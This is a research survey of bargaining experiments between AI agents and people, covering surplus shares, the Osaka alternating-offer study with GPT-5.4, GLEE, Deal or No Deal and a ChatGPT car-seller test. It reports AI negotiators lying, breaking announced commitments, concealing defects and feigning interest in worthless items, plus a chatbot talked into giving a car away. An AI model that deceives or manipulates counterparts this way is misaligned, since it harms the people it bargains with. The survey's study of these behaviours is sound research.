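# Negotiation and bargaining experiments between AI agents and humans

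## What is measured when people bargain with machines

In negotiation experiments between AI agents and humans, a person and a computer program bargain over something of value, such as a price, a job offer or a sum of money, while researchers record who ends up with what. In the 2010s, most of the programs were built specifically to negotiate. Meta's Cicero, presented in 2022, plays the board game Diplomacy and exchanges messages with human players. Most current work uses language models such as GPT or Claude, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can read and write messages. Some bargaining software is already in commercial use. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) lists Walmart's chatbots, which negotiate prices and terms with suppliers; Nibble, a bot that haggles with customers of the clothing retailer ASOS; and a bargaining agent on Xianyu, a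 Chinese second-hand marketplace.

The experiments bear on whether people would still gain from dealing with AI systems that bargain better than they do, and how much. Anyone can refuse a deal that is worse than no deal, so a person who knows her own position should end up better off than if she had walked away, even against a much stronger opponent. But her gain may be small, and the AI may make false statements during the negotiation.

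### The gain from a deal

Suppose the seller of a used bicycle will accept no less than $40 and the buyer will pay no more than $100. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. A reservation value normally depends on an outside option, which is what a party gets if there is no deal. Here a dealer has offered the seller $40, and the buyer can get an equally good bicycle elsewhere for $100. A sale therefore creates a total gain, or surplus, of $60. At a price of $85, the seller gets $45 of the surplus and the buyer gets $15, so their surplus shares are 75% and 25%. If they cannot agree, the negotiation ends in an impasse, each takes their outside option, and the $60 is lost.

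*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models built on business-school negotiation exercises, expresses the same idea in symbols. Party *i* values an agreement at *u*ᵢ and its outside option at *b*ᵢ, so its gain is *s*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ. The surplus is *P* = *s*₁ + *s*₂, and party *i*'s share is *s*ᵢ / *P*. Without a deal, *P* is zero and the share is undefined.

An average surplus share leaves out impasses, which affects how to read the results. A bicycle seller who holds out for $85 and closes six sales in ten has a share of 75% but an average gain of only $27 per attempt. A seller who always settles at $70 has a share of 50% but gains $30 per attempt. In a property-sale exercise that Zhu and colleagues ran between students and GPT-5, 7 of 89 sessions ended without a deal, and the reported shares come from a balanced subset of the other 82. An impasse is also sometimes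 the correct result. If the bicycle buyer's limit were $35, below the seller's minimum, there would be no surplus to divide. Zhu and colleagues screened their candidate models for the ability to walk away in such a case.

Neither the price nor the discount shows how the buyer and seller split the surplus. If the bicycle seller had first asked for $120, a price of $85 would be 29% off, but the buyer would still get only a quarter of the surplus. If the seller's minimum had been $80, the same price would give the buyer $15 of a $20 surplus, or 75%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an AI agent that paid $900 for an iPhone, typically priced at $1,000, when its principal (the person it was negotiating for) hoped to spend $500. If $500 was the most the principal would pay, the deal left them $400 worse off than buying nothing. If they would have paid up to $1,000,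 it left them $100 better off.

Laboratory researchers assign the reservation values themselves. They privately tell each participant what the goods are worth to him or her, and score or pay the outcome accordingly. In real markets, people keep their limits to themselves. Even with detailed records of offers and counteroffers on eBay, Freyberger and Larsen could only put bounds on buyers' and sellers' private valuations in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets*. They estimate that for the median product, 37% of negotiations end in impasse even when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. Theory predicts some of these failures. When each side knows only its own limit, each has a reason to misstate it, and in general no bargaining procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade goes through.

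### Dividing the gain and enlarging it

If price is the only issue, each extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. With a second issue, both can gain. Suppose the bicycle buyer needs the bicycle by tomorrow and would pay $30 more for next-day delivery, which costs the seller $10 in time and petrol. Delivery raises the surplus from $60 to $80. At a price of $100 with delivery, the seller gains $50 and the buyer $30, and both are better off than they were at $85 without it. But the seller's share of the surplus falls from 75% to 62.5%, which on its own would suggest that the seller bargained worse.

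Negotiation studies that involve several issues need to report the size of the surplus as well as how it was split. Zhu and colleagues measure a pair's surplus as a percentage of the largest surplus the exercise allowed. In a job-offer exercise covering salary, bonus, start date, location and other terms, 23 pairs of business students averaged 87.4%. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 96.0%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.0%. These figures measure how well two negotiators find trades that help them both, and they don't show how a person would fare against either model.

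### Lies, bluffs, broken commitments and silence

Researchers also want to know whether the machine deceives, but they don't all count the same things as deception. The bicycle seller could mislead the buyer in several ways. Saying "Someone offered me $90 this morning" when nobody did is a lie, meaning a statement the speaker believes is false and wants the listener to believe. "I can't go below $80" is a bluff about a reservation value. On a strict reading it is also a lie, but experienced negotiators half expect it. If the seller promises to drop off the lock on Friday and never does, that is a broken commitment, whether or not the promise was sincere when made. The seller could also mislead the buyer by not mentioning the crack in the frame.

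Legal ethics treats false statements, settlement intentions and silence differently. Minnesota's *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of fact or law. According to the official comments, however, negotiators ordinarily do not treat a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement as statements of material fact, and a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer relevant facts to the other side. An omission is misrepresentation if it amounts to a false statement.

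AI researchers often define lying differently. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues had a language model read each transcript and count lies using a written list of what qualifies. The list includes false claims about the speaker's own outside option, budget or limits, so much of what the Minnesota comments tolerate counts as lying. It excludes opinions, arithmetic mistakes and vague phrases such as "budget is tight". The counts are uncertain even with a list, since two human annotators' lie counts for 96 transcripts correlated at 0.64.

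*The Point of No Return* (2026) includes a dialogue in which a buyer asks about an item's problems and a seller, who has a private list of them, chooses to disclose or conceal each one. The paper counts every concealment as deceptive, even if the seller only stays silent. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs* (2026) studies a game about managing a shared environment, with no bargaining, and compares what each agent announced for its next turn with what it then did. The two did not match in 44% of announcements when the rules did not permit lying and in 65% when they did. The paper calls these figures lie rates, but the method detects broken commitments and cannot distinguish an agent that changed its mind from one that never meant what it announced. Outright betrayals, which the paper labels backstabbing, made up about 0.4% to 2% of announcements.

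### Subjective value

How people fare is measured by money and by their own judgement, which negotiation researchers call subjective value. It covers how negotiators rate the outcome, the process, the relationship and their own performance. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) identified these four parts in *What do people value when they negotiate*. They asked students, community members and practitioners what mattered to them in a negotiation, sorted the answers into 20 categories, and had theorists group those into four.

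Some evidence suggests that these feelings have economic consequences. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, had people negotiate in two rounds. Those with higher subjective value after round one did better in round two, individually and jointly, even after the researchers controlled for the first round's economic result. They were also more willing to negotiate with the same counterpart again, while economic results in round one had no such association.

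When people bargain with machines, their satisfaction can be hard to separate from the points they earn. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023) found that people who bargained with agents trained to be fair were more satisfied and liked the agent more than people who faced selfish ones, but the fair agents also left them more points. One selfish agent still earned ratings close to those of the fair agents, so the ratings did not simply follow the agent's training goal. Some evidence concerns only expectations. In a study by Sondern and colleagues (2025), cited by Fu and colleagues, people read descriptions of job negotiations and expected less trust and lower subjective value with an AI counterpart.

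When AI agents negotiate with each other, a language model may fill in the questionnaire itself. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that AI and human scores on the questionnaire correlate positively, which gives some support to using model answers in place of human ones. The two could still differ in their absolute ratings.

### Four designs and what each can show

Researchers have to make an AI and a person bargain with each other to measure directly what the AI takes from the person. In Zhu and colleagues' property sale, GPT-5 as the buyer took 60.3% of a fixed $200,000 surplus, and the student sellers took 39.7%. The average student was still nominally about $79,000 better off than with no deal.

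No pairs of students negotiated the same sale, so it does not follow that the students would have done better against a human buyer. Nobody swapped the roles either, and roles can matter a good deal. In a different price-only exercise between models, Zhu and colleagues estimated a role effect that would give one side about 62% of the surplus even if both sides were equally skilled. When they randomised the roles in a job negotiation with several issues, GPT-5's share against 40 students was 46.2%, which was not statistically significantly different from the students' share. Those students had just been coached in multi-issue bargaining.

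People's beliefs about the machine also affect how they bargain. Fu and colleagues had participants play an alternating-offer game, in which two players take turns proposing a split and delay costs both of them money. People offered more to human opponents than to an AI, and they accepted unfair AI offers more readily when the AI's earnings could benefit another participant. Results from experiments in which nobody receives the machine's winnings may therefore not predict how people would treat a machine that earns money for a company.

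A looser comparison gives people and machines the same task separately. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had private values for the chips and was paid a bonus equal to whatever they gained over their starting holdings. Language models played from the same starting positions, but each model played only against copies of itself. In the medium-difficulty version, the human groups achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain and the language models achieved up to 62%.

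People and GPT-4o reached those totals in quite different ways. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o made cautious, generous offers that its copies usually accepted, while people proposed trades closer to an even split and rejected more of them. Because people and GPT-4o each bargained only with their own kind, this design shows how well each found gains in that setting, but not whether people would have exploited GPT-4o's generosity if they had played against it.

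Experiments that pit AI against AI cost little to run, so their samples are large. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models and compared the outcomes with an equilibrium benchmark, the division that game theory predicts if both sides care only about money and reason perfectly. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time. Human buyers and sellers on eBay fail to agree far more often. The two settings differ in many ways, but the gap is a reason not to substitute a second model for a person.

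The shares from such runs also depend on the instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cautions that its figures describe behaviour under one common set of prompts and do not estimate a bias built into the models. People have a stake in these negotiations when the agents act for them. Stanford HAI reports a study in which weaker selling agents lost up to 14% of profit compared with deals between equally capable agents.

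Records of deployed systems come from negotiations over real money, and demand for such systems may be growing. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that half of all companies will use AI tools to help negotiate supplier contracts by 2027. But the early records cover a narrow range of purchases. According to Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Brave new procurement deals*, procurement professionals are using the first such tools for non-critical purchases, so the results may not carry over to contracts on which a supplier's survival depends. The records also lack the suppliers' reservation values, the lowest prices they would accept, which suppliers have good reason to keep private. A company's announced savings therefore show the discount it obtained, but not how close the price came to the supplier's minimum.

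## Bargaining games with fixed rules: people against language models

In a bargaining game with fixed rules, the players know how much money is on the table, who may make an offer and when, and what each gets if they fail to agree. Researchers can therefore calculate the equilibrium and use it as a benchmark for both the people and the AI.

The simplest of these games is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024) reviews earlier research in which proposers usually offered 40% to 50% and responders turned down offers of 10% about 90% of the time. If responders cared only about money, they would accept any amount above zero, so proposers should offer almost nothing. Researchers usually interpret a refusal as giving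 up money to punish an unfair offer.

Alternating-offer games also allow counteroffers. Fu and colleagues ran an experiment with this kind of game at the University of Osaka in March 2026, in which people bargained either with each other or with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

### The three-stage game and its equilibrium

Two players divide 100 points. At stage 1, the first mover offers the second mover a share. If the second mover refuses, he makes a counteroffer at stage 2. If the first mover refuses that, she makes a final offer at stage 3. If he refuses the final offer, both get nothing.

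Delay reduces the value of a point for both players, but faster for the second mover. A point received at stage 2 is worth 0.6 of a point to the first mover and 0.4 to the second. At stage 3, it is worth 0.36 and 0.16. In general, a player who agrees at stage *t* to take *x* points earns δ^(*t*−1) × *x*, where the discount factor δ is 0.6 for the first mover and 0.4 for the second. Fu and colleagues took these rules from an experiment that the economists Ochs and Roth ran with human players in 1989.

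The equilibrium benchmark comes from working backwards from the last stage. At stage 3 the second mover gets nothing by refusing, so the first mover can keep all 100 points, which are worth 36 to her by then. At stage 2 she will therefore refuse any counteroffer worth less than 36 to her, so the second mover has to offer her 60 points (0.6 × 60 = 36). He keeps 40, which are worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 to him. At stage 1 he should therefore accept any offer of at least 16 points. The first mover offers 16 and keeps 84, and the game ends at stage 1.

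The 78 participants came from the university's subject pool and were mostly students, 42% of them in engineering. All but four had used ChatGPT. Before playing, they had to pass an eight-question quiz, which included calculating how much a counteroffer must bring in to justify a refusal. Each then played ten rounds, with a randomly assigned role in each. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid participants 40 yen per point, plus a 500-yen fee. Participants received an average of 2,324 yen in total for about an hour's work.

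The three treatments had 26 people each. In one, people played each other. In the plain AI treatment, they played GPT-5.4 and knew that nobody would receive its points. In the beneficiary treatment, each participant had a 50% chance of being paid for her own points. Otherwise, she was paid for the points that an AI in the same role had earned from somebody else. Points that a person conceded to the AI could therefore add to another participant's pay. The instructions did not spell this out, but 24 of the 26 participants said afterwards that they had known it.

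### What people and GPT-5.4 did

People almost never made the equilibrium offer. Of their 390 opening offers across the three treatments, only two were at or below 16 points. On average they offered 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to the AI. They also proposed an even split much more often to each other (27 times) than to the AI in the plain treatment (9 times).

As first mover, GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points in 128 of its 130 games in the plain AI treatment and in 125 of 130 in the beneficiary treatment. These offers were more generous than the equilibrium, but people asked beforehand had expected even higher ones. GPT-4o was similarly generous when its copies traded chips in the experiment by Qian and colleagues.

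Fu and colleagues call an offer unfair if it gives the responder fewer than 50 points. People accepted 85.3% of unfair opening offers from other people and 86.0% of those from the AI. When the AI's earnings could go to a person, they accepted 97.6% of its unfair opening offers.

| | Person against person | Person against AI | Person against AI with a human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by a person | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
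| Unfair opening offers that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Games that ended in impasse | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Points earned by human first movers | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Points earned by human second movers | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| Human first mover's share of both sides' earnings | 57.5% | 62.4% | 61.5% |

Whoever moved first took the larger share. Human first movers earned 56.3 points against the AI and 51.4 against people. When the AI moved first, it nearly always asked for 60 points, most people agreed, and its opponents averaged 36.7. The paper does not report the AI's earnings, but they can be estimated from its other figures at about 35 points when the AI moved second and 52 to 54 when it moved first. Participants played both roles equally often, so averaging the two roles gives about 46.5 points a round for people playing the AI and about 44 for the AI. People who played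 each other averaged 44.7.

GPT-5.4 took slightly less than half of what the two sides earned. People did no worse against it than against one another, partly because they failed to reach a deal with each other more often than with the AI. When one person refused another's opening offer, 11 of the 15 games ended without a deal. Against the AI in the plain treatment, only five of the 38 games that went past the opening offer did.

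In regressions that account for the same person playing ten rounds, human first movers earned 4.5 points more against the AI than against people, with a standard error of 1.9. For second movers, the difference was 0.6 points with a standard error of 2.1, which is no evidence of a difference, although a simpler rank test in the paper was significant. The higher acceptance rate in the beneficiary treatment held up in a regression of the same kind.

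It is unclear why people refused so few offers in the beneficiary treatment. Fu and colleagues think participants did not want to cost another person money. The payment rule is consistent with this in one respect. It halved the chance that a participant's own points would count, so refusing an offer cost participants less on average than in the plain treatment, yet they refused less often. But the lower stake may have made people care less about any single offer, and 15 of the 26 participants said the rule had not much influenced their decisions.

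Players' responses also changed over time, although the overall acceptance rates were nearly equal, at 85.3% and 86.0%. In the last five rounds, people accepted almost every unfair offer from the AI but still refused some from other people. The researchers suggest that players came to see a low offer from a person as more deliberate than one from the AI. This is possible, but the explanation is based on very few refusals of the AI's offers in those rounds.

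Participants who faced the AI in the plain treatment reported less anger and disappointment than those who faced people, but they also felt less respected. Trust did not differ significantly between the two groups.

### Refusals that cost the AI money

Suppose a person moves first and proposes to keep 70 points and give 30 to GPT-5.4. The AI refuses and offers her 58. If she accepts, the AI keeps 42 points, which at stage 2 are worth 0.4 × 42 = 16.8 to it, less than the 30 it turned down. The person loses even more, since her 58 points are worth 0.6 × 58 = 34.8 instead of the 70 she asked for.

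Refusing could earn the AI more than 30 points only if it then kept more than 75 at stage 2, offering the person fewer than 25. Its counteroffers averaged 58 over the 20 refusals in the plain AI treatment, and all 20 refusals cost it money by this measure, as did 20 of 21 in the beneficiary treatment.

Fu and colleagues also tested the model outside the live games, presenting every opening offer from 0 to 100 to it 100 times. It accepted an offer of 24 in 30% of trials, 30 in 62%, 34 in 84% and 38 in 98%. When it refused, it usually offered the person 60, which is the equilibrium counteroffer. That counteroffer agreed with the backward calculation, but refusing an offer such as 30 did not, because the 40 points the model could expect at stage 2 were worth only 16.

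The model's written reasons do not establish how it arrived at its offers. In another 260 trials the researchers asked it to explain its opening offer, and it mostly wrote about delay costs and seldom about fairness. In one typical explanation, it wrongly stated that the responder's best hope after refusing was at stage 3, where all 100 points would be worth 16 to him. All 100 points at stage 2 would be worth 40. The model then concluded that 17 points would be enough to make acceptance worthwhile, but offered 40 anyway.

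People made costly refusals as well, but they then demanded more. After turning down another person's opening offer, they offered that person 27 points on average and tried to keep 73. After turning down the AI's offer, they offered it about 19. By the researchers' measure, 11 of the 15 refusals between people were costly, as were all 18 refusals of the AI. Much of that difference arises because the AI nearly always offered 40 points, the most a second mover can earn by refusing, so almost any counteroffer leaves that player worse off.

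Within a single game, GPT-5.4 was wrong to refuse, given that its instructions told it to earn as many points as possible. If it had accepted every opening offer in the plain treatment, it would have averaged 38.2 points as second mover instead of about 35. But its refusals also affect which opening offers earn a person the most. Suppose a person whose offer the AI refuses then accepts its usual counteroffer of 60, worth 36 points to her. With the acceptance rates above, an opening offer of 30 earns her 0.62 × 70 + 0.38 × 36 = 57.1 points on average. Offers of 34 and 38 earn 61.2 and 61.5. An offer of 16, which the model hardly ever accepted, earns little more than 36.

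People offered the AI 38.2 on average, which is close to the most profitable amount. Their lower offers to the AI may therefore partly reflect self-interest as well as weaker feelings of fairness, and participants who faced it in the plain treatment were somewhat more likely to say they had probed for the lowest offer it would accept. An AI that accepted 16 would have done better with the offers people actually made, but people who discovered this over ten rounds could have halved their offers. GPT-5.4 had no memory between rounds, so it could not have been building a reputation for toughness, but a company that used the same model in thousands of negotiations might still benefit from such a reputation.

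These results are for a general-purpose model at its default settings. The researchers told it little more than the rules, gave it no bargaining strategy and did not train it on the game. Small changes to the prompt affected its offers. It opened with 40 about 97% of the time in the live games. When the researchers also asked for an explanation, it did so only 75% of the time, and it chose the equilibrium offer of 16 in a tenth of those trials.

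A model may well be able to do better against people than GPT-5.4 did. By offering 40, GPT-5.4 secured 60 points in about 86% of its games as first mover, which would average 52 points even if it had earned nothing from the rest. To match that average, it would need 74% of people to accept an offer of 30, or 61% to accept an offer of 16. People reject low offers often enough that it probably would not reach 61% with an offer of 16. GPT-5.4 made too few offers other than 40 to show whether 30 or 35 would have earned more. A developer who wanted to win would try those offers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a model trained to win could take.

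The study also does not cover other distributions of bargaining power, because the researchers used only one pair of discount factors, which favours the first mover. They also cite Sonnegård (1996), in which larger monetary incentives changed what proposers offered. Here, an opening offer of 40 points was worth 1,600 yen, and only if the computer drew that round.

### Whether people treat an AI's offers differently

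The ultimatum game takes only one exchange, and several larger studies have used it to examine how people respond to an AI. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) is the largest. In its main experiment, 2,905 people played five standard games online. For some of their decisions, ChatGPT played in place of the other participant, who received whatever it earned. Proposers in the ultimatum game offered an average of 4.53 units when they knew ChatGPT would respond and 4.81 when they knew a person would, a difference of about 6%. In Osaka the difference was about 8%.

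In this study, the AI's earnings went to a real person, and proposers still offered less. This agrees with the beneficiary treatment in Osaka, where the average offer to the AI was 38.3 points, almost the same as when nobody received its earnings. This evidence suggests that people will be less generous to a company that bargains through an AI than to one that uses a human negotiator, even if they know that a person gets the money.

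Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people refuse more offers from an AI than from a person. In an early experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, as recounted in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, people refused unfair offers more often from a person than from a computer, although they refused many of the computer's offers too. *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) found the reverse in a 21-round ultimatum game, where people refused disadvantageous offers more often when they came from an AI. Dvorak and colleagues found a tiny difference in the same direction. The least that people would accept was 4.17 units from ChatGPT and 4.12 from a person. With almost 2,000 people in the comparison, the difference was statistically significant, but it would rarely change the outcome of a game.

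The results may differ partly because refusing an offer had different consequences across the experiments. If nobody receives the AI's money, refusing its offer punishes nobody. In the Osaka beneficiary treatment, a refusal could hurt a bystander who had no part in the offer. In the ChatGPT study, it hurt the person the AI was acting for. In some treatments that person had chosen to let the AI decide, so a responder could reasonably blame them for the offer. None of these experiments varied all of these conditions at once, so this explanation remains a guess.

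Fu and colleagues summarise two further ultimatum studies. Erlei and colleagues (2022) found that many responders preferred a human opponent to an autonomous AI even when the choice cost them money. This matters for gains from trade because people who pay to avoid an AI lose money before bargaining begins, and experiments that assign everyone a counterpart don't measure that loss. Ozkes and colleagues (2024) found that people on the whole treated human and algorithmic opponents much alike, but were more willing to give up money when an algorithm's earnings went to a human beneficiary.

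Disclosure also affects how people play. When participants in the study by Dvorak and colleagues could not tell whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, their decisions were about as favourable to the other side as when they knew they faced a person, even though they expected others to delegate decisions to the AI. Participants also let ChatGPT decide for them slightly more often when the other side would not find out (41% of decisions) than when it would (38%). A business whose bot passes for a person would therefore avoid the lower offers that a disclosed AI receives, which gives it a small financial reason not to disclose the bot.

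### Larger numbers and lower stakes: the GLEE data

In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) collected a much larger set of games between people and a language model. They recruited 3,405 players through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and matched them all with Gemini-1.5-flash, an inexpensive Google model from 2024. They also had 13 language models play one another under a wide range of rules. They then used regressions to estimate how much a person or a model earned in each role, relative to Gemini-1.5-flash in the same role.

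One family of games had players take turns to divide a sum of money, as in Osaka, but delay was cheaper. A player's money kept between 80% and 100% of its value from one round to the next, and the game could run for 12 rounds or more. When such a game has no fixed end and each player knows the other's discount factor, the equilibrium share of the first mover, Alice, against the second mover, Bob, is

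(1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A δ_B).

If both discount factors are 0.9, Alice gets 0.1 / 0.19, or 52.6%, so moving first should help only a little. In the Osaka game, the first mover should get 84%.

Moving first helped people a great deal. As first movers, they earned 6.6 points more than the baseline model (a point is roughly one percent of the sum at stake) and more than any of the 13 models. As second movers, they earned 17.1 points less than the baseline, far less than any model. In the Osaka data, however, people who moved second earned about as much as GPT-5.4 did in the same position.

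Shapira and colleagues attribute the gap to anchoring, the tendency to judge later numbers by the first one mentioned. When a model made the first offer to a person, that offer correlated at 0.63 with the model's final earnings, compared with 0.18 when a person made the first offer to a model. But if people often accept the first offer, it becomes the final result, and the two will correlate strongly even without anchoring. Scenario experiments by Shen and Jin (2024), which Fu and colleagues describe, give some support to the idea that people defer to machines in particular. Consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm had made the offer, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed.

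People did even worse in the second family of games, where players bargained over the price of a product. They earned 26.6 points less than the baseline model as sellers and 14.5 less as buyers, while none of the other models fell below the baseline. Some of this gap may reflect mistakes by the human players rather than better bargaining by Gemini. In 10 of the 16 combinations of buyer's and seller's values in the benchmark's full design, the buyer does not value the product more than the seller does, so no sale can benefit both. A person who accepted a price worse than her own limit in one of those games would lose money through a slip that has little to do with bargaining skill. Others may have missed worthwhile sales. The published averages do not separate these errors from hard bargaining over a real surplus.

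In other games there was no haggling, and a seller who knew a product's quality tried to persuade a buyer to take it at a fixed price. People out-earned every model in these games, by 20.5 points over the baseline as sellers and 54.8 as buyers. The people in this sample were therefore not weak at judging a sales pitch, although they were weak at bargaining.

Low stakes cast doubt on all of these results. The researchers paid $2,245 in total, or about 66 cents a player, and a typical instruction screen promised an average bonus of 15 cents. Of the 4,652 people who began a game, 27% failed one of two attention checks. In the games about dividing money, 22.7% of those who reached the final question could not say how quickly the money had been losing value, which they needed to know to judge any offer. The researchers excluded these players, so the published figures come from the more attentive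 ones. Even they had little reason to work out a counteroffer for a few cents. The Osaka students were far fewer, but they had shown that they understood the game and stood to earn more. Their results are probably a better guide to what people can do against a language model when they know the rules. The *GLEE* results may be closer to what happens when people bargain in a hurry over very little money.

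### When the retailer carries the risk

According to the summary by Fu and colleagues, Chen and Huang (2026) had human retailers bargain with language models acting as suppliers over both a wholesale price and a quantity. In most conditions, the results resembled those already established for bargaining between people. The models obtained higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the surplus only when the retailers bore the inventory risk and the two sides could exchange nothing but structured offers.

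Inventory risk falls on whoever has to pay for goods that do not sell. If a retailer buys 100 coats at $50 each, sells only 70 and cannot return the rest, she has spent $1,500 on unsold coats. To value a deal, she has to guess demand. In the Osaka game, by contrast, a player could work out the value of any offer with one multiplication. It seems plausible that people do worse against a model when offers are hard to value, but Chen and Huang's result also depended on the restriction to structured offers.

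Retailers who could write freely to the supplier did not lose out in this way, even when the risk was the same. They may have used the conversation to explain the risk and ask for a lower price, or the models may have conceded more when given an argument. Real suppliers and buyers can usually talk, as in Herold and colleagues' procurement chatbot experiments.

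## Negotiations in open conversation between people and machines

Players in the Osaka game could only name a number, or accept or refuse one. People who bargain in conversation can also ask what the other side wants, give reasons for a price, make promises and bluff. This gives a machine more ways to win, but also to make embarrassing mistakes.

### Programs before large language models

Researchers had people negotiate with machines long before the current language models. Lin and Kraus reviewed agents built for this in 2010, and in 2016 Mell and Gratch presented IAGO, a platform on which people negotiate with programmed agents. Fu and colleagues note that most of this work comes from researchers in automated negotiation and human–computer interaction, and that it typically involves negotiating over several issues or by chat.

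Designers usually wrote the strategy of these early systems by hand, as Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse (2023) recount in *Negotiating with LLMs*. One system they describe sold used cars in an online shop, with a strategy defined by a few settings, including the opening price, the final price, and the size and frequency of its concessions. Such an agent might open at $20,000, come down by $500 after every second offer, and stop at $17,000. Even a system this simple could improve buyers' attitude to the product and the value they saw in it. But a schedule like this one doesn't respond to buyers' arguments, so pointing out a dent would not earn a larger concession.

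Some later programs could respond to what people wrote. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) write in *Deal or No Deal?* that the systems they knew of first translated each message into a formal code and then chose the next move. For example, "I'd pay 50 if you deliver" might become an offer with a price of 50 and delivery included. The drawback is that someone has to design a new code for each subject of negotiation.

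### Learning to negotiate from transcripts

Lewis and his colleagues at Facebook's AI research laboratory wanted a program that could learn both the language and the bargaining from examples. They used a simple task in which two players see the same five to seven items, a mixture of books, hats and balls, and have to agree on who gets what. Each player privately learns what each item is worth to them, and the full set is always worth 10 points to each player. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so the two can't both score 10. After ten turns they may give up and each score zero, so the points a player gets from a deal are also that player's gain over not agreeing.

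The researchers collected 5,808 conversations between crowd workers, who earned 15 cents for each and another 5 cents for a perfect score. They then trained a neural network to predict the words of these conversations, given one player's values. The network wrote fluently but negotiated poorly because it compromised too readily.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the network on its scores. It held 4,086 simulated negotiations with a fixed copy of the imitation model, and the training strengthened the choices of words that led to good results. If a conversation was *T* words long and ended with a score of *r*, the word at position *t* received a credit of

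γ^(*T*−*t*) × (*r* − μ),

where μ is the average score so far and γ is 0.95. Words in an above-average negotiation therefore became more likely and words in a below-average one less likely, with the last words counting most. When the researchers let both copies learn, their messages drifted away from human language. That is why they kept one copy fixed, and after every four of these updates they trained the learning copy on human conversations again.

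They also gave the network a way to plan. Before each turn, it drafted ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the draft with the highest average score.

The researchers tested four versions against people, using item sets that were not in the network's training data. They told participants that their partners were other people, and few seemed to notice that this was untrue.

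| Version of the agent | Agent's average score | Person's average score | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Agent's score when there was a deal | Person's score when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Imitation and reward training | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| Imitation and planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Imitation, reward training and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 | 7.1 |

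Only the version with both reward training and planning outscored its human partners. When they reached a deal, it averaged 8.0 points to their 7.1. In 82.4% of these deals, no other division would have raised one player's score without lowering the other's, compared with 76.9% of deals between two people.

But 43% of its negotiations ended without a deal, so it earned slightly less per attempt than the version that only imitated people, and clearly less than the version that planned without reward training. The human partners lost even more, averaging 4.2 points against the toughest agent. When people negotiated with each other, they reached a deal 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points, apparently counting failures as zero. The item sets were not all the same, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an agent can slightly outscore people while leaving both sides with fewer points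 than two people would have earned.

Much of the problem comes from training against an imitation model. Against that model, the toughest agent reached a deal 94.4% of the time and scored 8.3 points to the model's 4.2. It often rephrased the same demand turn after turn until the model, which was prone to compromise, accepted. People often chose to walk away with nothing instead, much as responders do in the ultimatum game. The agent also tended to open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counteroffer, which frustrated its human partners.

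*Deal or No Deal?* became well known for a claim about deception. Lewis and colleagues found many cases where an agent asked for an item that was worth nothing to it, then later gave it up as though making a concession. In their example, the agent valued only the two hats, at 5 points each. It offered the ball in return for everything else, including four books that were worthless to it. When the person refused, the agent asked for just the hats and gave up the rest. It scored 10 and the person scored 6. The person had also misrepresented the ball's value, complaining that it would give them nothing when it was worth 2 points to them.

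The researchers wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. Their example supports a weaker claim, because the agent asked for the books but never said it valued them, which is closer to a bluff than a lie. The planning step can produce such a demand by simulating several openings and picking the one with the best average result, which requires no idea of what the other player believes. The paper also does not report how often the agents feigned interest, so it does not show whether they did so more often than people do. Later researchers have tested more directly whether language models lie.

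### How people got a free car from ChatGPT

By 2023 a general chatbot could negotiate from a paragraph of instructions, without being trained for the task. Schneider and colleagues set up ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 as a car seller at a public event in central Europe and recorded 41 negotiations, each lasting about eight minutes. They told the model that similar cars sold for between $10,000 and $50,000, and instructed it to maximise the price, negotiate hard and also agree on a fair price. The model always opened at $45,000. Participants knew the price range and that they were dealing with an AI. Passers-by could watch the screen, and in about a quarter of the negotiations two people played together.

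About 60% of the negotiations ended in a deal. The average price was about $21,700, with a standard deviation of $11,300. Roughly a quarter of the participants failed to get below $30,000, the middle of the range, and about a tenth paid less than the bottom of the range. One person got the car for nothing. In another conversation, from the researchers' tests of the setup, the model agreed to pay the buyer $379 to take the car.

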